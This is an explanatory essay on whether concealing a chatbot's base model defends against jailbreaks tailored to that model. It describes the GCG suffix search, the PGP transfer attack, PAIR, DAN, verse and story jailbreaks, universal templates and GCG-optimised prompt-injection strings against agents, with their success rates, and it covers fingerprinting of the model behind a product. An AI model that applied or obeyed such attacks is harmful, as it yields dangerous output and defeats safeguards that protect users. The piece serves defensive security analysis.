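# Hiding a product's base language model as a defence against attacks tailored to that model

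## Base models, tailored attacks and what concealment is supposed to do

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece. Making one from scratch costs more than most firms can afford, so companies that sell chatbots, coding assistants and similar products tend to start from a model that someone else made, called the product's base model. Some base models are open-weight, meaning the developer has published the weights (the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour) and anyone can download them. Others stay on the developer's servers, and product makers pay to use them through a programming interface.

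Some products do not name their base model, which may make them somewhat more secure. Attackers can tailor inputs to a particular model, and an attacker who does not know which model a product runs on may prepare the wrong ones. Concealment means withholding or disguising which base model and version a product uses. How much this protects a product depends on how closely the product resembles its base model and on what an attacker can find out from outside.

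### What sits between the user and the base model

The maker of a shop's customer-service assistant, for example, may first fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on the shop's own examples. This produces a derivative with a new set of weights. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) formally defines fine-tuning as starting from the released weights and adjusting them so that the model gives higher probability to the replies in the maker's private data. The derivative therefore starts as an exact copy of the base model, and only the extra training makes it different.

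The product's maker adds further layers around the weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the maker places before every conversation, where the user can't see it. Retrieval searches a collection of documents, such as a shop's returns policy, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Sampling settings control how random the choice of each word is. Filters, often smaller models, check the user's message or the model's reply and block what looks harmful.

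An outsider sees almost none of this. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, treat the product as a box that takes a query q and returns an output o:

o ~ s(LLM_v(q))

Here LLM_v is version v of the model, and s is the "prompting configuration", which consists of the system prompt, the sampling settings and any retrieval or similar machinery. The sign ~ marks a random draw, so the same question can get different answers. The user knows q and o, but v and s are hidden.

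Attackers face a difficulty even when they have an exact copy of the base model, because they still don't have the rest of the product. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that the user's message is only part of a longer input. An attack that worked on the base model alone is therefore surrounded by text the attacker has never seen, and a filter may block it even if the model would have complied.

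Cursor's coding model Composer 2 shows how extensively a company can train a base model further, and how outsiders can discover which one it used. In March 2026, VentureBeat reported, Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. Within hours, a developer had routed the tool's network traffic through a local program and read the model's identifier in an outgoing request. The previous version had blocked this kind of interception, according to the developer, and Cursor quickly blocked it again. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, later described the training on Cursor's behalf. It consisted of continued pretraining on data heavy with code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter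 of the total compute.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, for instance for help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its safety training should refuse. The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), which Tan and colleagues define for N attack prompts x₁ to x_N and a model f as

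ASR = (1/N) × [Judge(f(x₁)) + … + Judge(f(x_N))]

The judge returns 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. It can be a person, a simple text-matching rule or, very often, another language model. If 20 of 100 prompts get harmful replies, the rate is 20%.

Attack success rates from different studies often aren't comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains why, and one major reason is that attacks get different numbers of tries. The paper re-examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another on the same Llama 2 model. The first attack had 392 tries at each request, and the second had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The researchers also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each,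 at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful.

Judges make mistakes too, and not evenly. If α is the true chance that an attack succeeds, the rate a study can expect to measure is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In one of their examples two systems are equally vulnerable, with α at 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Its errors fall differently, though, and the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%.

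The value of concealing a base model is the difference between two attack success rates. One is the rate when the attacker prepared the attack on the product's true base model (a matched source), and the other is the rate when the attacker used a different model (a mismatched source). The difference is informative if a single study measures both rates with the same requests, judge and number of tries, but we learn very little by comparing figures from two papers.

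### Why open weights help an attacker

The best-known way to fit an attack to a model is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. GCG adds a suffix, a short string that often reads as gibberish, to a harmful request. The suffix is meant to make the model begin its reply by agreeing instead of refusing, since a reply that begins with agreement tends to go on to answer the request.

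The attacker searches for such a string by scoring each candidate with the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an agreeing opening, so a lower score is better. Testing every possible replacement for every token (a word or piece of a word) would take far too long, but an attacker who has the model's weights can compute a gradient, which estimates how much each replacement would lower the score. The search then runs the model on a sample of the promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process for hundreds of rounds.

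A product's chat window returns text and no gradients. But if the base model is open-weight, an attacker can download it and do the whole search for an attack offline, where the product's maker cannot notice. The result is a tailored attack, meaning one optimised or selected for a particular model. If the attacker then uses it without any feedback from the target, it is also a precomputed attack.

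Such suffixes vary in how closely they fit the models they were made on. An attack made on one model is said to transfer when it succeeds on another. When Zou and colleagues ran a search on four small open models, success against other companies' models rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, although the score on the source models had not got worse. They read this as a sign of over-fitting, which is what a company hiding its base model would hope for. Yet a suffix from the same four models succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 1.8% of requests to Claude 2, neither of which was used in the search. All of these models are now several generations old, so the percentages don't describe current ones.

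Renting a base model doesn't give an attacker its weights, but knowing its name still helps them. Pasquini and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the name can refine prompts against the provider's own interface and query the product only at the end. The product might limit the number of queries or detect a long run of odd ones. They say the provider's interface typically doesn't limit the number of queries.

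### Three attackers

How much concealment matters depends on who is attacking. One kind of attacker has the base model's weights but no access to the product while preparing. Tan and colleagues study a strict form of this case. The attacker knows which released model the product derives from and can do anything with that model, including fine-tuning copies as stand-ins for the product, but does not know the product's private data or training settings and never receives a reply from it. Concealment should hurt this attacker most, because the whole attack depends on downloading the right model.

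An attacker who can query the product is in a much stronger position, because they can use its replies to improve the attack. In one such query-adaptive method, called PAIR, a second language model controlled by the attacker repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on the replies. The attacker doesn't need to know which base model the product uses, but is limited by the number of queries and the risk that the product's maker notices. The attacker can also use queries to identify the model, which researchers call fingerprinting, and then prepare attacks offline.

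The least skilled attacker copies a prompt from a website. The standard example is DAN, a role-playing script that Tan and colleagues list among attacks that need no access to any model. They consider such prompts often weak because they don't use what a related model could reveal. Hiding the base model hardly hinders this attacker, since at most it removes a hint about which prompts to try.

### Obscurity, keys and designs

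Protecting a system by hiding how it works is usually called, disparagingly, "security through obscurity". The classic objection to it comes from military ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over a long period. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. By "system" he meant the material part, such as tables, code books and machines, which too many people have to carry and which the enemy might capture in any battle. He explicitly excluded the key, which correspondents must be able to change whenever they like under another of the six requirements.

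Kerckhoffs also rejected an argument that resembles the modern case for frequent version changes. Some authorities held that a breakable cipher was good enough, because wartime orders lose their importance within three or four hours and the key can always be changed. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages matter for longer than a day, and that once the enemy has solved one message, they can immediately read every other message under the same key. He considered the ability to change keys essential, but called it "un avantage trompeur", a deceptive advantage, because nobody should count on managing it through all the accidents of a long campaign.

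In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon put the principle into mathematical form by assuming that "the enemy knows the system being used". He expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system. He answered that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run, because one must expect an opponent to find the system out. He added that if the type of cipher really is unknown, one can treat the choice of type as part of the key and ask how much that part adds.

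Shannon's second answer applies to a hidden base model. He measures the size of a key by the logarithm of the number of equally likely possibilities. A simple substitution cipher has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, or 88 bits. The fingerprinting tool in *LLMmap* distinguishes 42 model versions. If a product were equally likely to run on any of these, the identity of its base model would amount to about 5.4 bits, and a patient attacker could prepare 42 attacks and try them all.

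A base model, like a system's design, is also much harder to replace than a key. After a key leaks, its users can prevent further loss by picking another at random. There are few strong base models to choose from, and each would need new fine-tuning and testing. Cursor used about three quarters of Composer 2's compute for training on top of Kimi K2.5, and could hardly have switched base models the week the name got out. Other firms may also use the same base model, so one precomputed attack might work against all of them. The maker is seldom the only one who knows which base model a product uses. Cursor obtained Kimi K2.5 through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, which was in a position to know.

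The comparison with ciphers is limited because a sound cipher with a public design still has a secret key, whereas a language model with a public name has no equivalent unless the maker adds something like a private change to each deployment. The principle therefore implies that the designer should build the rest of the product as if the name were already public, but it does not prove that hiding the name is useless.

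### Hiding the model, changing the model

Hiding a base model's identity is a different practice from changing its version. Hiding the identity keeps the attacker from knowing which model to prepare for, whereas an attack already prepared for one version may not work on the next. Providers of rented models often offer snapshots, which are dated and fixed versions such as gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, and a product can switch from one to another. A firm could announce every such change on its website and still get whatever protection the change brings. If a firm instead kept its base model secret for years without changing the weights, an attack that worked on the first day might keep working.

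A firm's silence about its base model does not show that it expects the silence to protect it from attacks. VentureBeat inferred that Cursor had commercial motives, because investors valued the company at nearly $30 billion as a maker of AI and not just a packager of it, and a Chinese base model was awkward with some customers. Cursor gave no such reason, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) relayed a report that China's internet regulator was investigating accusations that the two companies had passed users' prompts to Claude, the model of the American company Anthropic. These accusations are more serious than Cursor's omission but still unproven. If they are true, some users were dealing with a different model from the one advertised.

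As a security measure, hiding the identity rests on a chain of claims, and it needs all of them:

1. The success of an attack depends on which model the attacker prepared it for.
2. The attacker does not already know which model the product uses.
3. The attacker cannot find out.

A little arithmetic shows how the claims combine. Let m be the success rate of an attack from a matched source and u the rate from a mismatched one. Let p be the chance that the attacker ends up with the right model, whether through a leak, through testing or by luck. The attacker's expected success rate is then

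p × m + (1 − p) × u

and concealment has lowered it, compared with an open announcement, by (1 − p) × (m − u). Suppose, with invented numbers, that m is 60% and u is 20%. An attacker who never hits on the right model succeeds 20% of the time. One who gets it right nine times in ten succeeds 56% of the time, so the secret has bought four percentage points. If m and u are equal, it buys nothing at any value of p.

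The formula covers a single attempt with a precomputed attack. An attacker who can submit several, each made for a different model, will usually do better than u without knowing which model the product uses, and a query-adaptive attack doesn't need a source model at all. Version changes lower m without changing p, provided that a suffix made for last month's snapshot fails on this month's.

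## How products inherit weaknesses from their base model

Knowing a product's base model helps an attacker only if the product still has the base model's weaknesses, and it may not. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and a GCG suffix can fit its source model so closely that even a small change might stop it from working. If fine-tuning reliably stopped such attacks, a company could disclose its base model without making its product easier to attack this way.

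### Forty derivatives and an attacker who never sees them

Tan and colleagues tested this in *One Leak Away* with eight open-weight chat models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3, Qwen, Qwen2.5, Deepseek, Gemma and Baichuan 2. Each has between 7 and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The researchers fine-tuned every model separately on each of five public datasets, producing 40 derivatives to stand in for products. Two of the datasets contain general instructions, two contain programming tasks, and one contains maths word problems.

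The training was light. Each run made one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples, and training a 7-billion-parameter model took about 45 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors. A small firm adapting an open model might do something similar.

The attacker is the strict kind described earlier, who has the base model's weights but never gets a reply from the target. The main test used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection.

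They also sent all the models AdvBench requests without any jailbreak. The base models and the derivatives refused nearly all of them, and the two Llama 2 models refused every one. This check was necessary because fine-tuning can damage safety training even when the new data is harmless. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, by Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, describes language models as vulnerable to jailbreaks, particularly after such fine-tuning. If the derivatives had stopped refusing harmful requests, any attack would have worked on them, and its success would not have shown that they inherited a weakness. The check rules out this general collapse, but not a subtler loss of resistance that appears only under attack.

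To count inherited weaknesses, the researchers use the transfer success rate (TSR). For N attack prompts x₁ to x_N, a source model f_src and a target model f_tgt, it is

TSR = (1/N) × [S₁ + … + S_N], where Sᵢ = Judge(f_src(xᵢ)) × Judge(f_tgt(xᵢ))

The judge returns 1 or 0 as before, so Sᵢ is 1 only when the same prompt succeeds on both models. Suppose 80 of 100 prompts work on the base model and 60 of those 80 also work on the derivative. The TSR is 60 out of 100, or 60%. A prompt that fails on the base model but works on the derivative doesn't count, so the TSR can be lower than the plain attack success rate on the derivative but never higher.

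### What the attacker gained from the base model

The researchers' own attack, Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), requires the base model's weights and a few fine-tuned copies, which the attacker can make or download. Like GCG, PGP searches for prompts that work on the base model, but it looks for ones that also seem likely, judging by the base model's internal activity, to keep working after fine-tuning.

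Averaged over the five derivatives of each base model, PGP's transfer success rate on AdvBench ranged from 62.6% for the larger Llama 2 to 89.0% for Deepseek. GCG, run on the same known base models, reached 9.4 to 39.6%. Attacks that used no knowledge of the base model mostly stayed below 25%. These included the DAN role-play script, translation of the request into other languages, and ArtPrompt, which disguises words as pictures made of text characters.

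The one clear exception was GCG-Ensemble, which reached 40.2% on derivatives of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It searches for suffixes that work on several models, in the hope that they will also work on unknown ones. But the search used that same Llama 2 model and Vicuna, which is itself derived from Llama 2. The suffixes were therefore optimised on the base model of these targets, even though Tan and colleagues group the attack with methods that use no knowledge of the base.

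The researchers then repeated the comparison on HarmBench, a second collection of harmful requests. These are the average transfer success rates over each base model's five derivatives, in per cent:

| Base model | PGP, base known | GCG, base known | Best attack without knowledge of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73.6 | 25.0 | 38.4 (GCG-Ensemble) |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.8 | 11.6 | 23.8 (translation) |
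| Llama 3 8B | 67.0 | 24.2 | 16.2 (translation) |
| Deepseek 7B | 88.2 | 25.2 | 23.6 (GCG-Ensemble) |
| Qwen 7B | 73.2 | 17.0 | 26.8 (ArtPrompt) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.4 | 31.0 | 18.6 (translation) |
| Gemma 7B | 54.4 | 16.2 | 16.6 (translation) |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 78.2 | 40.8 | 21.4 (GCG-Ensemble) |

Knowing the base model helped surprisingly little with GCG. On four of the eight models, an attacker who ignored the base model and used the best general method would have done at least as well. This comparison slightly favours the general methods, because a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which one would work best. Still, knowing the base model helped a lot only when the attack was designed to exploit it.

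GCG-Ensemble also did very badly on some close relatives of its source models. It reached 38.4% on derivatives of the smaller Llama 2 model but only 1.2% on derivatives of the larger one. Knowing the model family may not be enough to make a suffix of this kind work.

Some prompts that fail on a derivative never worked on the base model either. Dividing the TSR by the attack's success rate on the base model roughly separates these failures from the losses caused by fine-tuning. On HarmBench, GCG succeeded on 28 to 70% of requests to the base models, and between 30 and 58% of those successes carried over to the average derivative. PGP succeeded on 81 to 100%, and between 55 and 88% carried over. So even ordinary suffixes survive fine-tuning fairly often, although nobody selected them for it.

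Keeping a derivative's weights private gave limited protection. Even when the researchers gave GCG each derivative's weights, it did worse on HarmBench than PGP working from the base model on seven of the eight families. AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts, beat PGP on four families when it had the derivative's weights. Access to the product's weights can therefore help, but an attacker with a good method needs little beyond the public base model.

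The attacker also did not need to know what the product was for. In one test, the target was a Llama 2 derivative trained on programming tasks. PGP's success rate was 76% using three fine-tuned copies, none of them trained on programming data, and 72% when one of the three was. On another target, one copy worked nearly as well as three, with a success rate of 59% compared with 67%.

Access to the product's replies improved the attack slightly. On the five derivatives of the smaller Llama 2, PGP reached 66 to 78% without querying the target and 75 to 85% with queries. A maker who quickly blocks suspicious users would remove that improvement but leave most of the attack's effectiveness.

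### When the attacker has the wrong base model

None of these comparisons measures how much knowing the base model helps an attacker, because PGP and a DAN script differ in much more than what their users know. Measuring that requires running the same attack from a source model that matches the product's base model and from one that doesn't.

Tan and colleagues also ran PGP on each base model and tried the resulting prompts on derivatives of the others. Many of these mismatched pairs still had rates above 60%, though prompts from the worst source model averaged about 37%. For comparison, the matched rates on the eight derivatives trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, average 75.1%.

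The matched success rate, m, is about 75%. The worst source model averages about 37% against mismatched targets, so u, the average over all mismatched pairs, is at least that high. Perfect concealment could therefore lower the attacker's success rate by at most about 38 percentage points on average. An attacker who picked a better source would lose much less. Where the mismatched rate is 60%, concealment lowers the success rate by about 15 points, or by about seven and a half if the attacker also has an even chance of identifying the base model.

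Those are real reductions, but they would not make a product safe when 60% of the attacker's prompts still work without the right base model.

An earlier version of *One Leak Away* reached nearly the opposite result. The targets were five derivatives of the smaller Llama 2. PGP succeeded on 54 to 69% of requests when it started from the right base model. When it started from any of five wrong ones, including the larger Llama 2, it never succeeded on more than 4%, and in 19 of the 25 combinations of source and target it succeeded on only 0 or 1%. The researchers concluded at the time that knowing the base model accurately was essential. On those figures, hiding the base model would have been an excellent defence against anyone who could not identify it.

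The attack changed between the two versions. The earlier one used gradients to choose the tokens of a suffix, guided by the model's last layer. The later one randomly varies a prompt and keeps the promising variations, guided by several layers, and its prompts read like ordinary language. The most likely explanation for the different results is that a suffix fitted token by token depends on peculiarities of a single model, whereas a readable prompt exploits something many chat models share. GCG-Ensemble's poor results on the larger Llama 2 would fit this explanation. However, nobody has isolated the cause, and the targets also differed.

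If that explanation is right, the value of concealment depends heavily on the method of attack, which the attacker chooses. A company that tested concealment against the earlier PGP would have found it an almost perfect defence. The newer attack, from the same research group, would then have succeeded much of the time without the attacker learning anything more about the product.

### Why fine-tuning leaves the weaknesses in place

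A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and the final hidden state determines the next word. Fine-tuning changes how the model answers in some situations, but the model usually still represents most inputs in much the same way, including those that lead it to comply with a harmful request.

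Tan and colleagues looked for signs of this in the base models. They generated attack prompts with GCG, recorded the base model's hidden states for each, and noted which prompts also worked on fine-tuned copies. Then they trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict the outcome. If h is the hidden state for a prompt, the probe computes

w · h + b

and predicts transfer if the result is positive. The list of weights w defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and b is a constant. The researchers tested the probes on derivatives that had played no part in the training.

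The probes were correct about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better on later layers than on early ones. Because the probes use only the base model, that model must already contain some information about whether a prompt will still work after fine-tuning.

A probe can predict an outcome without having found its cause. The better evidence is that PGP uses the probes' directions to steer its search, and the resulting prompts transfer more often. For one Llama 2 derivative, the researchers replaced the linear probe with other kinds of classifier. Two nonlinear ones predicted transfer slightly more accurately (82.7% and 80.5%, compared with 77.4% for the linear probe), but attacks that used them succeeded only 3% and 2% of the time, compared with 69% for the linear probe. Accuracy alone was therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier had found a direction that an attacker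 could use. The researchers suspect that the nonlinear methods distort the geometry of the hidden states.

A base model and its derivatives seem to be similar in how they represent inputs overall, and an attacker can't find this similarity by looking for unchanged weights. The researchers compared the layers of Llama 2 before and after each of the five fine-tuning runs and couldn't identify any that clearly stayed the same. In image-recognition models, fine-tuning does leave some layers more or less alone, so old weaknesses can survive in them, and several transfer attacks rely on this. An attack borrowed from that field, which targets stable layers, reached at most 12.2% on HarmBench.

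Derivatives of the same base model also resemble each other, so attacks can transfer between them. Prompts that PGP prepared on one fine-tuned Llama 2 also worked on other fine-tuned versions, at rates the researchers call moderate but consistent. If one company publishes the weights of its derivative, an attacker can therefore use them to attack another company's product built on the same base model, even without the base model.

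### Other ways of adapting a model

Companies adapt models in several ways, and the main experiment covers only one. The researchers also varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and the number of passes through the data. Neither made a systematic difference to PGP on the Llama 2 derivative they tested. Training on a different prompt format raised PGP from 69% to 73%, and training on hard reasoning problems gave 65%.

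Many firms save money with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, about 0.06% of the model in this experiment. A model trained this way should keep most of the base model's weaknesses, and PGP did about as well on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LoRA models as on the fully fine-tuned ones.

The attack also still worked after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce replies that a second model scores highly. This result is more informative than the one for LoRA, because RLHF is one of the methods developers use to teach refusals. The attack remained effective after quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and after watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text a model writes.

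Deliberate safety training during fine-tuning helps somewhat, but more than half of the attacks still work. When Tan and colleagues added 1,000 examples of harmful requests with refusals to the training data, PGP's average success rate across the eight families fell from 75.9% to 64.9%. Circuit breakers, which train a model to disrupt its own internal states when they lead towards harmful output, lowered the average to 58.6%. The researchers got a much larger reduction by secretly rearranging the base model's weights before fine-tuning.

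The researchers also ran the main test on two models with 70 billion parameters. PGP averaged 59.2% across five derivatives of Llama 2 and 54.8% across five derivatives of Llama 3. The averages were higher for smaller models of the same generation, at 69.6% and 62.6% for the two smaller sizes of Llama 2 and 75.8% for the smaller Llama 3. This might mean that larger models pass on fewer weaknesses, but two families are too few to establish a trend.

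The comparison is also uneven. The 70-billion-parameter derivatives all used LoRA because full fine-tuning at that size is expensive, and Tan and colleagues say they don't know whether the result would hold for full fine-tuning. A product maker with a large budget could change the model much more than they did.

### Similar models are weak in similar places

If shared representations explain inheritance, jailbreaks should also transfer between models that have no common parent but represent inputs similarly. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. That gives 380 pairs, counting each direction of transfer separately.

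Their similarity measure uses only harmless prompts, so that two models don't look alike merely because both refuse the same things. They took 10,000 ordinary instructions and recorded each model's hidden state at the end of every prompt, about four fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt they then found the 100 others with the closest hidden states in the same model. If G is the set of all such neighbour links in one model and G′ the set in another, the similarity is

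|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

or the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one of them has. Two models with identical neighbours score 1. If they agree on 50 of every prompt's 100 neighbours, they score 50/150, or about 0.33. The measure depends on which prompts lie close together and ignores the actual numbers in the hidden states, so it can compare models of different sizes.

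Angell and colleagues applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They collected ten replies to each prompt from every model, about two million in all. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 1 according to how harmful and useful it was. A jailbreak's strength on the source model is the average of its ten scores. It counts as successful on the target model if at least one of its ten replies there scores 0.5 or higher.

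They then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target), using the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 means strength on the source doesn't help predict success on the target, and 1 means it predicts success perfectly.

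Similarity predicted transfer better when the models were more alike, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. The relationship was even closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which suggests that it will not disappear as models grow. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so a company can't assume that an unusual base model will protect it.

An attacker who cannot name the base model may still have a close relative of it, which could be good enough for developing attacks. This weakens concealment even if nobody leaks or works out the base model's identity. Angell and colleagues also found that they could make a source model more similar to a target by training it on the target's harmless replies.

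The AUROC result doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. A very resistant target could have a high AUROC even if only a handful of prompts worked on it, provided those prompts were strong on the source. The study also included no fine-tuned products, because all 20 models came from their original developers. A lightly fine-tuned derivative probably resembles its base model more closely than two separately released models resemble each other, which would put it in the range where transfer was never weak. This is an inference from the two studies together, and neither tests it directly.

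### From a bare derivative to a finished product

The derivatives in *One Leak Away* are simpler than most products, which normally have a system prompt that the attacker has not seen. One defence in the study gives some idea of how much this matters. It adds a fixed system prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly, and it lowered PGP's average from 75.9% to 69.6%. A longer prompt with more specific restrictions might lower it further, but the attack still worked with unfamiliar instructions in front of it.

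A larger gap is that the researchers did not test a moderation classifier, a filter that judges whether a request or a reply is harmful. Many commercial products have one, so the rates of 60 to 90% apply to the model inside a product and could be well above what an attacker would achieve against the whole system. The researchers did test a filter that rejects text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. It catches gibberish suffixes well but made no difference to PGP, whose prompts are readable.

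The judge also counted some replies as successes that would be of little use to an attacker. Two people read 50 randomly chosen replies that the judge had marked as harmful, all from the Llama 2 derivative trained on Alpaca. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37. In the other 13, the model complied but gave only vague or incomplete information. If the same proportion held for all of PGP's successes on that derivative, counting only the useful replies would lower its success rate from 69% to about 51%. The annotators did not read the replies marked as harmless, so their check can't show how many successes the judge missed.

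The effect of much heavier training is less certain. The 45-minute runs involved far less training than Cursor gave Composer 2. Training on that scale could change the internal representations enough to remove many inherited weaknesses, or it could leave those weaknesses in place because it focuses on writing code. The experiments on learning rates and repeated passes don't settle this because they all used the same modest dataset.

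The attacks that don't use knowledge of the base model are weak baselines for PGP. They date from 2023 and 2024, and some were already weak against the models in the study. DAN never succeeded on either Llama 2 model. Two query-adaptive attacks, PAIR and a related method called TAP, had success rates of 0 to 5% on derivatives of the smaller Llama 2, but that model is unusually resistant to them. On the base models themselves, PAIR succeeded on 4% of AdvBench requests to the smaller Llama 2 and 47% of the same requests to Deepseek.

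## Attacks that work without knowing the base model

Hiding the base model doesn't hinder an attacker who tries the same prompt on every chatbot they can find, because they don't need to know which model each one runs on. Tan and colleagues tested older attacks of this kind for comparison, and those did badly, but newer ones work on many companies' models.

### One prompt, many companies

Harmful requests written as verse are a simple example. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, sent the same 20 poems to 25 models from nine companies. They sent each poem once, did not adapt it to any model and used each company's default safety settings. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to all 20 poems and GPT-5 nano to none.

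The researchers had picked those poems by hand, so they also had a language model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse. The share of unsafe replies rose from 8% for the prose versions to 43% for the poems. A model's developer was a better predictor of the result than its size. The rate for poems was 72% on DeepSeek's models, 66% on Google's, 9% on OpenAI's and 5% on Anthropic's.

An attacker who learns that a product runs on a DeepSeek model can therefore expect attacks written as poems to work on it. But knowing the model doesn't help the attacker write better poems, and it is quicker to test a poem on the product than to identify its model.

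Three open-weight models judged the replies, and people checked a sample. The choice of judge can change such figures greatly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by a keyword search, and 2.7% when scored by a language model with detailed instructions. The gaps between companies in the poetry study are more trustworthy than the success rates themselves, because the same judges scored every model.

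Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on flagship models in the summer of 2026, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into templates that can hold any harmful request. They generated 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500 without optimising them for any particular model. They called a template "universal" if, on a single model, it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A universal template therefore may not work on other models.

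Of the 500 hand-chosen templates, 385 met this standard on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These add up to 616, so at least 116 templates must have met it on both models, though perhaps for different kinds of harm. No template met it on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The random templates suggest how much money this sort of attacker could save by knowing a model's name. About one in 16 met the standard on Grok 4.5, and the researchers put the average cost of finding one at $58. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, about one in 56 did, at an average cost of $278. An attacker who knew that a product ran on Grok 4.5 could look for a template that someone had already found for that model, and finding one would save roughly $58. Searching on the product itself might cost more, since its maker could add filters or notice the failed attempts.

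Prompts copied word for word from the internet tend to work less well because companies patch the ones that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues therefore rewrote most of the techniques, and they say the underlying mechanism is what carries over between models. Some automated methods need almost no searching. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports about one call per successful attack on most of the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models in its tests, with Claude models as the exception.

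### The same approach on finished products

Both of the larger studies tested models through their developers' interfaces, without the layers that another company's product adds. For *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, testers instead attacked 17 popular consumer products by hand, through the same web pages that customers use. The results date from November 2024. The study comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against misuse of AI and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

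The testers used six single-message strategies and two that build up over a conversation. They wrote five prompts for each combination of strategy and goal, and sent each prompt five times. At least some of the attacks succeeded against each of the 17 products. For harmful content, the single-message strategies succeeded 21 to 28% of the time, depending on the type of harm, and the conversation strategies succeeded 40 to 55% of the time. This comparison favours conversations because the team chose the two most effective conversation strategies it knew, but a much wider range of single-message strategies.

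Putting the request inside a story worked better than either conversation strategy, with success rates of 52 to 74%. The old DAN script's success rate had fallen to between 7.5 and 9.2%.

Unit 42 had expected the products to have robust defences on top of those in their base models. At least in 2024, these extra defences were not enough to stop testers who used well-known techniques and treated each product as a black box.

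Better filters could block attacks that work without knowing the base model. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks with filters on both the input and the output, and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter.

### Optimised suffixes are different

GCG suffixes are much less general. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested them on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. The models trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies, were extremely hard to jailbreak even when the search for a suffix ran directly on them.

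A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence for concealment, since a suffix made for the right model might have failed too.

More recently, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied prompt injection against agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. They used GCG to optimise strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and then tried the successful ones on other models. The strings worked 48 to 61% of the time on Qwen3-4B itself and 22 to 36% of the time on three larger Qwen3 models. The rate was up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

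Hiding the family name could give a product built on a Qwen model real protection against these strings. The GPT-5 result is weaker evidence about concealment than it seems, because outsiders don't have GPT-5's weights and couldn't have made a suffix tailored to it for comparison.

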